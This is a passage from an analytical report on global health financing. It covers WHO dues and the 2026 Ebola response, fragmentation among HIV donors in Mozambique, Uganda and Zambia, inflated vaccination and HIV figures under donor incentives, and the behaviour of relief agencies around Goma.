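A new Ebola epidemic tested both the reforms and the cuts. On about 5 May 2026, WHO issued an alert about a deadly outbreak in Ituri, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. A laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed on 15 May that it was the Bundibugyo species of Ebola, according to The Intercept (2026), and Tedros declared an international emergency two days later. WHO acted far faster than in 2014, when it took months to declare an emergency, the failing that the inquiry criticised most sharply.

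The epidemic still grew to 11,613 confirmed infections and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus had probably spread for months before anyone recognised it. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior official at the American aid agency USAID, told Michigan Public (2026) that American cuts had badly weakened disease surveillance in Congo, but the State Department denied that its changes had harmed the response. Think Global Health gives a separate explanation, that the most widely available tests in the country do not reliably detect Bundibugyo virus.

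WHO considers insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that in November armed men attacked one town, killing 66 people and burning down three health facilities. MSF's president complained that "vast amounts of money" had gone to the response while many frontline workers had nothing to work with. A shortage of money may have made this epidemic worse, but so may war, unsuitable tests and poor delivery, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

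### Dues when the largest payer leaves

Dues do not protect an organisation's income when a member leaves, and they can increase the loss. A member's wealth largely determines its share of dues, and the American share was 22 per cent. If WHO had run entirely on dues at those shares, the American withdrawal would have cost it 22 per cent of its income instead of 14.

Dues do let the remaining members share the loss. They approved the second 20 per cent rise in dues four months after Trump's order, in a single vote that bound all of them. The rise brings in $180 million, which replaces about two thirds of the missing American dues but less than a fifth of the total missing American funding.

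Dues also seem to hold up better when governments economise. Germany is cutting its global health spending, but its dues to WHO are rising slightly (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*). China is now the largest payer of dues, while its voluntary giving stayed low in 2025 (The Star, 2026, *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?*). In May 2025 a Chinese vice-premier promised WHO another $500 million over five years, but 17 months later a Taiwanese news site reported no record of any payment (林, 2026, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*).

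However, WHO can do little to make members pay. It collected about 70 per cent of the dues for 2025. The United States owed three quarters of the unpaid $184 million, and 46 other countries had also not paid by the end of the year. The main penalty is the loss of voting rights, which has no effect on a government that has left. Leaving can even bring influence. Sridhar and Woods note that the United States quit UNESCO in 1984 and returned 18 years later, citing radical reforms there. Rivalry and disagreement between states can thus affect a body through its dues as well as through earmarked gifts.

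WHO's members will vote in May 2027 on the next increase in dues, for 2028–29. Their target is for dues to cover 50 per cent of the base budget, which is an imperfect measure of success because the share also rises when the budget shrinks. A 20 per cent rise worth $180 million implies dues of nearly $1.1 billion over two years, about 20 per cent of the base budget WHO first planned for 2026–27 and about 26 per cent of the one it got. The target also leaves out emergency appeals, so WHO could reach it and still have to ask donors for money in the first weeks of an outbreak.

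## HIV programmes: parallel donors in the same countries

While governments were refusing to raise WHO's dues, they found far larger sums to fight AIDS and sent much of the money through new programmes. Annual AIDS funding in low- and middle-income countries grew from $300 million in 1996 to $8.9 billion in 2006, according to *Following the Funding for HIV/AIDS* (Oomman, Bernstein and Rosenzweig, 2007). The study, done with local researchers for the Center for Global Development, an American think tank, examined three of the largest donors in Mozambique, Uganda and Zambia.

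### Three donors, three sets of rules

The World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, started its Multi-Country AIDS Program (MAP) in Uganda in 2001. The Global Fund, which collects money from many governments, was founded in 2002, and the United States founded the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) in 2003. By 2004 all three donors were working in Mozambique, Uganda and Zambia. In 2006 PEPFAR supplied 62 per cent of the money for HIV in Zambia, 73 per cent in Uganda and 78 per cent in Mozambique. The Ugandan government supplied 5 per cent and the Mozambican government 2 per cent. PEPFAR still provided nearly two thirds of the world's international HIV aid in 2017, according to amfAR's *Data Watch* (2019).

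These countries had already begun to coordinate their donors. Zambia adopted a "sector-wide approach" in 1994, Uganda in 1999 and Mozambique in 2000. Under this approach, donors support one government health plan instead of running separate projects. But the plans had little or no money for antiretrovirals, which keep HIV in check for as long as patients take them. The new donors could pay for the drugs but doubted that governments could deliver them reliably. Uganda regularly ran out of some medicines, and Zambia's central medical store did not know how much individual clinics used. In *Seizing the opportunity on AIDS and health systems*, Oomman, Bernstein and Rosenzweig (2008) find it unsurprising that donors bypassed such systems in an emergency.

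Each donor also had its own rules.

| | PEPFAR | Global Fund | World Bank's MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the money | Mostly international groups, largely American, outside government | Usually the national government | The national government first |
| Who buys the drugs | Its own contractors | The recipient, or an agent if the recipient's system is weak | The government, under World Bank rules |
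| Proof of drug quality | Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | WHO's list of approved drugs, or approval by a strict regulator | WHO's list |
| Payment | Once a year | In instalments, depending on results | In instalments |
| Reporting | Its own indicators and database | Mostly national data, in the Fund's format, with extra indicators | Mostly national data, with separate reports to the Bank |

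### Drugs, records and wages

In Zambia, a PEPFAR contractor found at least seven logistics systems among the government, donors and other buyers of antiretrovirals. PEPFAR paid the contractor to draw up a plan for consolidating them, but the plan did not cover how PEPFAR itself bought drugs. Some Zambian health officials told the researchers that PEPFAR had resisted their requests to take part in its purchasing. PEPFAR's officials in Lusaka declined to be interviewed, so this account comes only from the Zambian side.

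Donors duplicated each other's work most in buying, forecasting and record-keeping. Most of the drugs then went to the same central warehouse, and in Zambia they travelled on the same trucks as ordinary medicines. The clash over quality rules also had the useful side effect of dividing the drugs among donors. In PEPFAR's early years, the American regulator had approved almost none of the cheap generic drugs that governments preferred for new patients, so PEPFAR concentrated on drugs for children and for patients who needed second-line treatment, and left most of the first-line drugs to other donors.

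Clinics had to keep separate records as well. Zambia's health ministry typically grouped patients as under five or over five, while HIV programmes wanted figures for adolescents and young adults. PEPFAR's recipients collected these figures directly from clinics and paid health workers for the extra work. PEPFAR also supported a treatment database. Its designers had meant it to fit into the ministry's system, but it ended up separate. A second system gave patients an electronic card with their medical record. By December 2007 it covered 135 centres and about 130,000 records, but it automated only HIV services and antenatal care.

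Pay also drew staff toward HIV work. A clerk in a PEPFAR-funded programme in Zambia earned about twice as much as a registered nurse in the public service. Donors' wage supplements for this work gave public health workers a reason to spend less time on other patients. All three donors mainly funded short courses for existing staff and spent very little on training new nurses and doctors, although the shortage of health workers was among the worst constraints in all three countries. This gap resembles the unbuilt register in the earlier example, because a newly trained nurse helps every programme in the country and no donor can claim the nurse's patients as its own.

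In Uganda, competition among donors affected the counts of HIV patients on treatment. An official at the health ministry described donors clustering around the few clinics that offered treatment and "all counting the same patients". One PEPFAR-funded provider reported more than 35,000 people on treatment, but had included patients who had died or moved to other clinics. The ministry then switched to the clinics' own reports, a change many donors resisted. This is one official's account, although Oomman and colleagues also cite reports of donors competing to have results credited to their own money. A PEPFAR project also delivered children's HIV drugs to public clinics when the ministry had already ordered drugs for the same purpose. The ministry's shipment was no longer needed when it arrived and went to another country.

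The donors' planning and purchasing schedules did not match either. PEPFAR rewrote its plan for each country every year, which took its staff's full attention and much of its recipients' time. Oomman and colleagues recommended a two-year cycle. A Mozambican official complained that, under World Bank rules, a single purchase could take three years.

Mozambique avoided some of this duplication. The Global Fund put its money into a common fund for health, and the health ministry's system supplied most of the indicators that the Global Fund and the World Bank wanted. PEPFAR paid for stock-control software that worked for all medicines, whereas in Uganda and Zambia most of its support went to HIV drugs alone. PEPFAR's share of the funding was largest in Mozambique, which fits the argument that a dominant donor has more reason to pay for common goods. But PEPFAR bought its own drugs there and did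 not share its analysed data with the ministry. Three countries are also too few to separate the effect of a dominant donor from that of a government that already had a common fund.

### What the money achieved

Before these donors came, people in the three countries could get antiretrovirals mainly by buying them privately at fairly high prices. By 2005 treatment in Zambia was free. PEPFAR paid for four regional laboratory centres in Uganda. HIV drugs rarely ran out, though this may be due more to the size and funding of their supply chains than to the chains being separate. In 2007 Uganda's central store sent antiretrovirals to 220 clinics and hospitals, but had to supply ordinary medicines to more than 1,900.

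The best-known independent estimate of lives saved by PEPFAR comes from a 2012 study in the medical journal JAMA, led by Eran Bendavid of Stanford University. It compared adult deaths in nine African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its money, including Mozambique, Uganda and Zambia, with those in 18 others, and estimated that the programme had prevented about 740,000 adult deaths between 2004 and 2008. The American government credits PEPFAR with more than 25 million lives saved since it began, but the government runs the programme and its figure relies on modelling. Neither estimate cleanly separates PEPFAR's effect from that of the Global Fund, which paid for treatment in many of the same places.

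Nobody knows whether one shared programme would have saved more people. Oomman and colleagues lacked the evidence to tell whether the donors' procedures affected health. PEPFAR's money moved faster because most of it bypassed governments, while the Global Fund's and the World Bank's money was held up in ministries. A few people interviewed in Ghana and Sierra Leone for *Synergies and fragmentation in country level policy and program agenda setting* argued that fragmentation is sometimes necessary for quick gains in health, although most saw it as disruptive.

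Parallel donors could also cover for one another. After the Global Fund suspended its grants to Uganda in 2005, PEPFAR bought drugs that patients would otherwise have lacked. Under a single programme, their treatment would have depended on the outcome of one funder's dispute with their government.

### Why it lasts

Fragmentation was still the norm in global health twelve years after the Center for Global Development's second study. Spicer, Agyepong and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why in *‘It’s far too complicated’*, reviewing 68 publications and interviewing 20 senior people from aid agencies, governments and research institutions. The interviewees were well placed but few, and the study does not rank the causes it identifies.

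One cause is the number of organisations active in global health, which a 2018 count put at 203, up from about fifty in 1960. Each has its own reporting rules and funding cycles. WHO has the legal mandate to coordinate them but neither the money nor the authority. Some interviewees thought that donors had set up the Global Fund and UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV, partly because they doubted that WHO could do the job.

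Interviewees also said donors need to claim credit at home, which favours single-disease programmes over health systems that take decades to improve. HIV received 24 per cent of health aid in 2017, when it was the eighth leading cause of early death. The share going to health systems fell from 16 per cent in 2001 to 11 per cent in 2017. Comparing HIV's share of aid with its rank is a little unfair to HIV programmes, since the disease would have ranked higher without the treatment they paid for.

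The organisations have reasons to resist consolidation. "I think fragmentation is good for many actors", one academic told the interviewers, pointing to the jobs and careers that large funds sustain. Spicer and colleagues cite an observation that in fifty years of aid no major global health organisation had closed or merged.

The main donors to HIV programmes were allies, so rivalry between hostile states explains little of the duplication. Governments commonly paid into the Global Fund but also kept their own HIV programmes to retain control. An interviewee at a donor agency said that the United States would not put everything into one fund for fear of losing control. Governments can therefore split up a common task even when they agree on its purpose.

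The donors were also secretive, though this seems to have been partly a result of competition. PEPFAR did not systematically share its data with the three governments, and the World Bank did not publish its programme data because it regarded them as the governments' property. Spicer and colleagues argue that global health organisations often hide their activities from one another because they are competing.

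### Four attempts to coordinate

UNAIDS began work in 1996 to coordinate the UN's response to AIDS. It consists of a small secretariat and its "cosponsors", ten UN agencies and the World Bank, which divide the work among themselves. It replaced WHO's global AIDS programme, so WHO did give up part of its role. The cosponsors otherwise kept their own boards and budgets, and the World Bank ran MAP while belonging to UNAIDS. PEPFAR and the Global Fund, the two largest sources of money, were outside the arrangement.

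The UNAIDS board has since concluded that eleven lead agencies were too many. UNAIDS's *Terms Of Reference PCB Working Group on the further transition and integration* (2026) lists six agencies, including WHO and UNICEF, that will remain lead cosponsors. The other five, including the World Bank, will become affiliates.

In 2004 donors and governments endorsed the "Three Ones", under which each country would have one national AIDS plan, one coordinating authority and one monitoring system. Three or four years later, fieldwork by Center for Global Development researchers covered all three principles, though it was not designed to evaluate them. The researchers found a national plan and a national AIDS council in each country studied, but the councils were short of money and staff, and in Uganda some donor-funded organisations did not report to the council. No country had a single monitoring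 system, because every donor still required its own information.

The Global Fund gave up some control in Mozambique by paying into the common fund, which the country had created before the Three Ones existed. PEPFAR kept its money separate. By 2008 it was instructing its country teams to describe how they would move from PEPFAR-only reporting to a single national system. The planned change applied to reporting and left PEPFAR in charge of buying and spending.

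The International Health Partnership of 2007 was broader, asking donors to support each country's overall health plan. Spicer and colleagues report that reviewers were often disappointed by how donors carried it out. Participation was voluntary, donors could sign without giving up money or control, and nothing happened to those that ignored their promises. One interviewee described such agreements as "basically pieces of paper". Another closely associated the partnership with Gordon Brown, the British prime minister who promoted it, and said it "disappeared" once he left office.

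The Lusaka Agenda of December 2023 set out five changes to make the Global Fund, Gavi and similar bodies contribute more to countries' own health systems. *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* (Witter, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes research that informed the Agenda, including interviews, consultations and a survey with 335 participants based in 66 countries. The research found that the funds had few incentives to work together while they competed for the same money. The governments and foundations that financed them had the power to force change but had not acted together, partly because the existing funds served their interests. Some participants thought that certain governing boards had been designed to prevent change.

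Witter and colleagues collected their data before the Agenda existed, so their study explains the obstacles it faced but cannot show what it achieved. The economists Borowitz, Zhao and Leroueil (2026) wrote in August that the Global Fund, Gavi and Unitaid, which works to bring new health products to market, still had separate departments for health financing, supply chains and monitoring, and that their teams were doing nearly identical analysis in the same countries. Borowitz used to be the Global Fund's chief economist and knows these departments from the inside, but the article does not estimate how much the duplication costs.

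### UNAIDS and the funds in 2026

Falling aid budgets have created the strongest pressure to consolidate. In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026 as part of a wider reform to cut costs. The UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation, which represents non-governmental organisations on the UNAIDS board, objected at once, saying it wanted to keep leadership and coordination on HIV, not defend an institution for its own sake.

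The UNAIDS board rejected closure on 26 October 2026 and chose to turn the organisation into a smaller "hub". *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the secretariat had already cut its staff from 608 to 294, leaving 19 at its Geneva headquarters. Its budget for 2026 is $85.1 million. Under the working group's plan, the secretariat would keep advocacy, coordination, data and targets, and support for community groups, while the cosponsors would take over its technical work. The outcome goes to the UN's Economic and Social Council, which the UN timetable had scheduled to decide in November. That month, health ministers from southern Africa warned that disruptive reform could endanger the goal of ending AIDS by 2030, according to UNAIDS (2026), which has an interest in publicising the warning.

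The cuts have therefore fallen on the coordinating body, and its new form gives it no more power over the large donors. Its budget is less than 2 per cent of the roughly $5.2 billion a year that the Global Fund was raising when Witter and colleagues studied it. Friends Europe's *Development Assistance for Health* (2026) points out that Mozambique's progress against HIV still depends heavily on the Global Fund and PEPFAR. Because of this, both donors can still set their own terms there.

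Borowitz and colleagues want to merge functions inside the large funds. They would start with the money that the Global Fund and Gavi each spend on general health systems, where the overlap is greatest and takes up the most government time. They would also move the Global Financing Facility, a World Bank trust fund for the health of women and children, into the two funds, and combine supply chains and monitoring. Decisions about vaccines and particular diseases would stay separate. They argue that institutions resist mostly to protect their own influence, and that earlier reformers made matters worse by failing to say what would not change.

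Their method is to make consolidation a condition of the next "replenishment", the periodic round in which donors pledge several years of money to a fund. No earlier attempt did this. It resembles the cheapest solution in the example of the four agencies, where donors pay for cooperation with money they were going to give anyway. However, the big donors would have to set the same condition at the same time, and Witter and colleagues found that they had not managed to act together.

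A merged supply chain would also have to replace the backup that the duplicate chains provided by accident. When the Global Fund stopped paying in Uganda, PEPFAR could step in because it had its own contracts and suppliers. If the donors combine their purchasing, they will need a reserve stock or a second supplier, which will use up some of the savings.

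## Immunisation and HIV figures: when funding depends on the numbers

In Uganda, several donors counted the same HIV patients because each needed a result to show. Other donors have gone further and paid for the count itself, or financed the bodies that produce it. This pressure can distort evidence in several ways. A clinic may report vaccinations that it never gave. An honest statistician with poor data may choose the higher of two defensible estimates, knowing that their employer uses it to raise money. Even if all the figures are sound, a donor may have decided which questions researchers are paid to study. An independent count can expose false reports and leave less room for choice to estimators with a stake in the result, but it can't answer questions that nobody studied.

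### Twenty dollars a child

Gavi's partners include governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation, a very large global health donor. From 2000 Gavi ran a scheme that rewarded poor countries for vaccinating more children, under rules described by Perakis and Savedoff (2015) in *Does Results-Based Aid Change Anything?* For the first three years, a government received an advance based on how many children it expected to reach. After that, Gavi paid $20 for every child above the first-year target who had received three doses of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). The government could spend the money on anything in the health sector.

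Suppose a country's target was to vaccinate 400,000 children and its health ministry later reported 450,000. Gavi would pay $1 million for the additional 50,000 children. If clinics had vaccinated only 427,000, the country would have earned $540,000, and the other $460,000 would be a reward for 23,000 vaccinations that never took place.

The ministry that received the money also counted the vaccinated children, by adding up reports from its own clinics. Outside auditors inspected each country's reporting system once, and a country that scored above 80 per cent could then claim rewards. Gavi set the reward at $20 per additional child, close to the estimated average cost of vaccinating a child, but a later evaluation estimated that each additional child cost $53. The reward therefore covered less than half the cost of reaching another child, while adding one to the records cost almost nothing.

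Perakis and Savedoff doubt that greed drove governments, because the payments were small next to national health budgets. They think the scheme worked mainly by drawing officials' attention to the coverage figure. That attention could still have inflated the figure, since a nurse whose supervisor cares about one number has a reason to exaggerate it even if the nurse receives none of the money.

### Reported and surveyed children

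Household surveys don't rely on ministry figures, because interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask which vaccines the children have had. In *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008) used surveys to estimate DTP3 coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, with a statistical model to fill in the years between surveys. They then tested whether the gap between a country's official figure and its survey figure was wider when Gavi was paying. They allowed for changes that affected all countries at once and for lasting differences between countries, so a ministry that had always exaggerated by the same amount did not count as evidence that Gavi's payments widened the gap.

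Gavi's payments significantly widened the gap between officially reported coverage and survey estimates. Fifty-one countries in the scheme had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million, with a range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 per additional child, Gavi should have paid about $150 million, but it had paid $290 million. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), 39 of the 51 countries had overstated their gains and eight had understated them. Niger and Mali reported coverage of almost 100 per cent when surveys suggested about 50 per cent.

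Surveys and clinic records also differ where nobody pays for results. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) lists ordinary reasons: mothers forget doses, health workers tick boxes for injections they did not give, and mass campaigns vaccinate some children twice. The true figure probably lies between the two sources. These errors make any estimate of how many children were missing less certain, but they do not explain why the gap grew when the payments started.

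A comparison with measles vaccine strengthens the case against the payments, because the same health systems recorded both vaccines but Gavi rewarded only DTP3. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official figures with household surveys in African countries and found that the overstatement of DTP3 coverage grew after Gavi introduced its reward, while the overstatement of measles coverage stayed about the same. In the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, they put the effect at a 5 per cent overestimate of DTP3 coverage across 41 African countries, which is much smaller than the gaps in Niger and Mali. The Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa*, which uses their work, cautions that most of the discrepancies may come from other causes, such as weak supervision and outdated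 population figures.

Sandefur and Glassman found a similar pattern in schools funded by national governments. When African governments abolished school fees and began paying schools for each pupil, the gap between official enrolment and survey figures grew by roughly 10 percentage points. The governments paying the schools were themselves misled, so the pattern can occur without foreign aid. Any funder that pays per head and relies on the recipient's own count can expect the reported number to rise.

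A later study, Dolan and MacNeil's *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (2017), did not find this effect. It matched 71 national surveys with official figures for 2009 to 2013. Official coverage was typically 26 to 30 percentage points higher than survey coverage for all five vaccines or doses checked, and DTP3 was no more inflated than the rest. The gaps are large partly because the study counted vaccinations in the surveys only if they were written on a card. The result need not contradict the earlier work, because Sandefur and Glassman looked at the change after 2000, whereas Dolan and MacNeil compared vaccines at a time when Gavi had tightened its checks and far fewer countries were earning rewards.

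Gavi appears to have raised vaccination coverage even after allowing for over-reporting. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* repeats its analysis with household surveys alone and estimates that Gavi's support raised coverage with the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine by about 8 percentage points and with the measles vaccine by about 11.

### Gavi's reply and its new check

Gavi froze the reward payments within a week of the study, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008). It then investigated with WHO and concluded in its *Immunisation services support ISS update* that only eight countries might have been overpaid, by $30 million to $40 million in total, and that nobody had misappropriated funds. Most of that sum was for a single country, which had so far received only half of it.

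Gavi objected that Lim and colleagues had combined the advances with the rewards. This objection is strong, because governments received the advances before they had any results to exaggerate. Gavi's complaint that Lim and colleagues ignored uncertainty in their models is harder to accept, since they published a range for the amount that Gavi should have paid.

Gavi's own calculation had a different weakness, because it compared countries' reports with the yearly coverage estimates of WHO and UNICEF, which Lim and colleagues had already found too optimistic. Both agencies are partners in Gavi, and its *2009 Work Plan Information/Update* (2010) shows that Gavi was paying them for some of their work under a four-year plan worth $297 million. The overpayment was probably between Gavi's figure and the $140 million implied by the surveys.

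Gavi also asked outside experts to review its data. They advised it to keep the scheme, use the WHO and UNICEF estimates to calculate rewards, and base part of each reward on the proportion of children vaccinated, according to Gavi's *Update immunisation services support ISS*. A country where births are rising can vaccinate more children every year while the share vaccinated falls, and Gavi would still have paid it under the old rule.

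Twelve countries remained suspended while Gavi examined their figures, and Gavi had cleared six of them by late 2010, according to its *Country programme update 2009* (2010). Nigeria, one of the other six, had exceeded its target and helped push rewards to their peak in 2006, but WHO and UNICEF put its coverage at 42 per cent in 2009. Sixteen countries earned rewards for 2009, half as many as for 2006, although Gavi attributes the fall to rising coverage, which left fewer additional children to immunise. Gavi later replaced the scheme with broader grants for health systems, part of which depended on coverage. Perakis and Savedoff note that it began to check figures against household surveys in some countries, but agreed on the method with each government separately.

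### The 2007 cut in the HIV estimate

UNAIDS relied on the size of the HIV epidemic in its appeals for money, and it helped to produce the estimates of that size, though it was not paid for each infection it estimated.

In 2007 James Chin, an epidemiologist who had run HIV surveillance and forecasting at WHO, published *The AIDS Pandemic*, which accused UNAIDS of inflating its estimates. The following year he wrote in the NZ Herald that UNAIDS had "systematically exaggerated" the epidemic and that this had been useful for raising money. The American Spectator's *An Epidemic of Falsehoods* quotes him as saying that each step of an estimate offered a range, and that the UN almost always chose the high end. He did not accuse UNAIDS of inventing data.

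UNAIDS's *Response to the book The AIDS Pandemic* (2007) denied that political or fundraising aims had influenced the data. It pointed out that an international group of experts, chaired by an academic from Imperial College London, recommended the methods, and that UNAIDS published its corrections.

The largest correction came within months. In July India cut its estimate from 5.7 million people with HIV to 2.5 million. In November UNAIDS cut its world estimate from 39.5 million to 33.2 million, according to aidsmap's *UNAIDS reduces estimate of global HIV prevalence to 33 million*. India accounted for about half of the reduction, and amfAR reported that India and five African countries together accounted for 70 per cent of it.

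When UNAIDS applied the new method to 2006, it got 32.7 million people with HIV, slightly fewer than in 2007, so the epidemic had not shrunk. The old figures relied heavily on tests at clinics, which statisticians had treated as a guide to the whole population. India now had results from a household survey of more than 100,000 people, and it had increased its regular testing sites from 155 in 1998 to 1,120 in 2006. Lalit Dandona, who had studied HIV in southern India, said in Medical Xpress' *Study* (2007) that the old official method was invalid and gave results two to five times too high.

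The new data show that Chin was right that the estimates were much too high, and that UNAIDS was right that better surveys explain when and why they fell. They do not show whether anyone preferred the higher numbers because of their effect on donors. Sampling from clinics and a preference for alarming figures would both make the estimates too high, so the errors alone cannot show whether such a preference played a part. Chin inferred the motive largely from the pattern of errors. His critique also had a sponsor with its own views, the International Policy Network, a free-market think tank that distributed the NZ Herald article.

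The best evidence on motive comes from Elizabeth Pisani, another epidemiologist, who spent years working under UNAIDS, according to spiked's *AIDS epidemic?* (2008). In her book *The Wisdom of Whores* (2008), she wrote that she and her colleagues made nothing up but deliberately presented the numbers in their worst light. Her admission concerns presentation and does not show that anyone adjusted the estimates. UNAIDS also published the cut under its own name, although the NZ Herald reported that the agency would then have to change its estimate of the money needed.

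The exaggeration mattered most because it affected where money went. Chin argued that warnings of general epidemics in Asia had led donors to spend on people at little risk, and he roughly estimated that this wasted $5 billion or more over five years. UNAIDS accepted that infection had stayed contained in Asia's general population, but replied that even low rates there meant very large numbers of infected people. The same doubt about advisers with an interest in the outcome arises when agencies that deliver food assess hunger, and when offices that want AI mandates advise on them.

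### The malaria memo

In February 2008 The New York Times reported on a memo that Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme, had sent to the Director-General, Margaret Chan. Kochi warned that the Gates Foundation paid for so much malaria research that leading scientists had become a "cartel". Because their grants were linked, he wrote, each had an interest in protecting the others' work, and WHO was struggling to find independent reviewers. He feared that the foundation, which made its decisions in private, would in effect take over WHO's role in setting policy.

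His main example was a plan to give infants doses of a malaria drug at their routine vaccination visits. Kochi thought the evidence was too weak for WHO to recommend it, and complained of heavy pressure from the foundation and scientists it funded. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, disagreed, saying that it did not hold scientists captive and that it encouraged outside review.

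Later in 2008, an American expert committee, which the foundation had asked to review the evidence, judged the method worth further investment. WHO recommended it for parts of Africa in 2010. The foundation may therefore have been right about the drug, but Kochi's complaint was that few people could have said so if it had been wrong, a problem that could exist without anyone falsifying a trial. His memo is also one official's view of a dispute in which his own office stood to lose influence.

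Donors' influence over what gets studied is easier to document in national statistics. The Center for Global Development's report on African data found that outside donors provided 54 per cent of the statistics office's budget in Tanzania and 36 per cent in Kenya. Donors tend to pay for national sample surveys that let them compare countries, while governments more often want frequent figures for each district so they can allocate their budgets. In Tanzania, some funders wanted to replace the questions used to measure poverty with a standard set from other countries, which would have broken a series almost 20 years long. The compromise was to keep both sets of questions.

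Donors also rarely pay salaries but do pay daily allowances for fieldwork, which gives staff a reason to prolong surveys and neglect their core work. An essay in Humanity's *Evidence Based Policy or Policy Based Evidence?* compares this to donors bypassing a weak health system and leaving it no better.

### A second set of estimates

Lim and his co-authors worked at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which the University of Washington had opened in 2007 with money from the Gates Foundation and the state of Washington. The foundation was a partner in Gavi, but it also paid for the vaccine study that embarrassed Gavi. A dominant donor therefore does not always get findings that suit it.

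IHME's work on vaccines overlapped with that of WHO and UNICEF, but it was a real check because it used its own method and reached a different answer. It led Gavi to suspend payments and change its rules, and WHO and UNICEF to add more sources of data to their method. The check was possible because the household surveys already existed, the institute did not need the ministries' permission to use them, and neither rivalry between states nor secrecy obstructed it.

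The institute had interests too. Its director, Christopher Murray, responded to the findings by saying that "independent, contestable measurement needs to become a condition of funding", which would create work for bodies like his. His advice still seems sound, because the vaccine figures had gone wrong in the way he described, and Perakis and Savedoff, who had no such stake, also call for independent verification.

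Having two estimators created new disputes. In 2012 Murray and his colleagues estimated in The Lancet that malaria had killed 1.24 million people in 2010, nearly twice WHO's figure of 655,000. Much of the difference came from deaths among adults and older children, which WHO thought were rare in places where people build up immunity by repeated infection. Neither side could count the deaths directly, because many of the dead had never seen a doctor and no official had recorded the cause. The disagreement at least showed how uncertain both numbers were, which a single published figure would have hidden.

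Registering births and deaths would help settle such arguments. The Center for Global Development's report cites a 2013 UNICEF finding that only 60 countries, none of them in Africa, had complete registration, while donors routinely spent millions on surveys and one-off evaluations.

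## Relief in Goma, Bosnia and after the 2004 tsunami, and the cluster system that followed

Gavi's payments gave health ministries a reason to report more vaccinations than clinics had given, while relief contracts can give agencies a reason not to report misuse of aid. Cooley and Ron (2002), in *The NGO Scramble*, trace this to how donors buy relief. In wars, contracts usually last three to six months, and several organisations bid for each one. The winner hires staff, rents offices and leases equipment, and can recover those costs only by winning more contracts. It also receives a fixed percentage of each contract's value for overheads. An agency that reports misuse may lose its contracts, and if rivals are waiting to take over the work, the misuse may continue anyway.

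Cooley and Ron tested the argument on three cases, largely through interviews. One concerns the consulting firms that Western donors paid to help reform the economy of Kyrgyzstan. Donors often asked the Kyrgyz side whether to renew a firm's contract, so firms put up with officials who watered down the reforms. Among dozens of projects, Cooley and Ron found only one that the contractors had ended because the government did not cooperate. The other two cases involve charities and public bodies, which, unlike these firms, do not exist to make money.

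### The camps around Goma

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised a genocide, chiefly against the Tutsi minority. A Tutsi-led rebel army then defeated the government, and Hutu soldiers and civilians fled. The Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, studied the relief effort for a group of donors and agencies. According to its *Joint Evaluation of Emergency Assistance to Rwanda* (1996), about 850,000 people crossed into the area around Goma, in what was then Zaire, within five days in July. About 50,000 of them died in the first month from cholera, dysentery, dehydration and violence.

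More than 200 organisations came to Goma and competed for over $1 billion in relief contracts, many of them from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Their work saved many lives. But the forces responsible for the genocide regrouped near Goma and used the camps as a safe haven. They recruited refugees, trained fighters, sold some of the relief goods and attacked Rwanda from there, and grew to more than 50,000.

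Cooley and Ron describe one respected charity, which they call "Refugee Help" to hide its identity. At the height of the crisis, overheads from its Goma contracts covered 13 per cent of its headquarters costs. Managers remembered headquarters pressing them for more contracts. Many staff saw that the aid was helping armed groups, but the charity never debated the problem internally or wrote a position paper on it.

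Refugee Help could have tried to organise a joint threat by the relief groups to stop handing out food until someone drove the militias out. It faced much the same choice as an agency deciding whether to pay into the shared register in the earlier example. A joint threat might have helped everyone, but a charity that made the threat alone would probably have lost its contracts and changed nothing. During a security crisis in one camp, another Western group signalled that it would take over Refugee Help's contract at once if the charity paused distribution. One member of staff thought that if the charity left, the others "would have just carried on without us".

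The Belgian branch of MSF refused to bid for new contracts in Goma and campaigned against the militias instead. Cooley and Ron think this case supports their argument, because the branch could protest only by leaving the contract system. But it was able to leave, so an agency's values and its other income must matter too. Catholic Relief Services, which can draw on money from Catholic dioceses, has likewise turned down government and UN contracts for projects it thought misguided.

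Competition explains the agencies' silence better than it explains the militias' hold on the camps. UNHCR could do little about the militias without Zaire's cooperation or a military force. Western soldiers came to Goma only to help with relief and had no mandate to deal with the violence. In the ODI team's judgment, there was no satisfactory solution before March 1995, when UNHCR began paying and equipping a unit of Zaire's presidential guard to police the camps. The team blamed the worst failures of the whole crisis on governments' political and military choices.

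The agencies did control how they handed out food. At first they relied on camp leaders, who diverted rations, and malnutrition was high among old people and in households headed by women. Some agencies began giving food directly to households much earlier than others that faced the same insecurity, which suggests that the slower agencies' attitudes contributed to the delay. The evaluators also found that some agencies inflated their achievements and played down problems, as Cooley and Ron's argument predicts.

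### Coordinators with and without money

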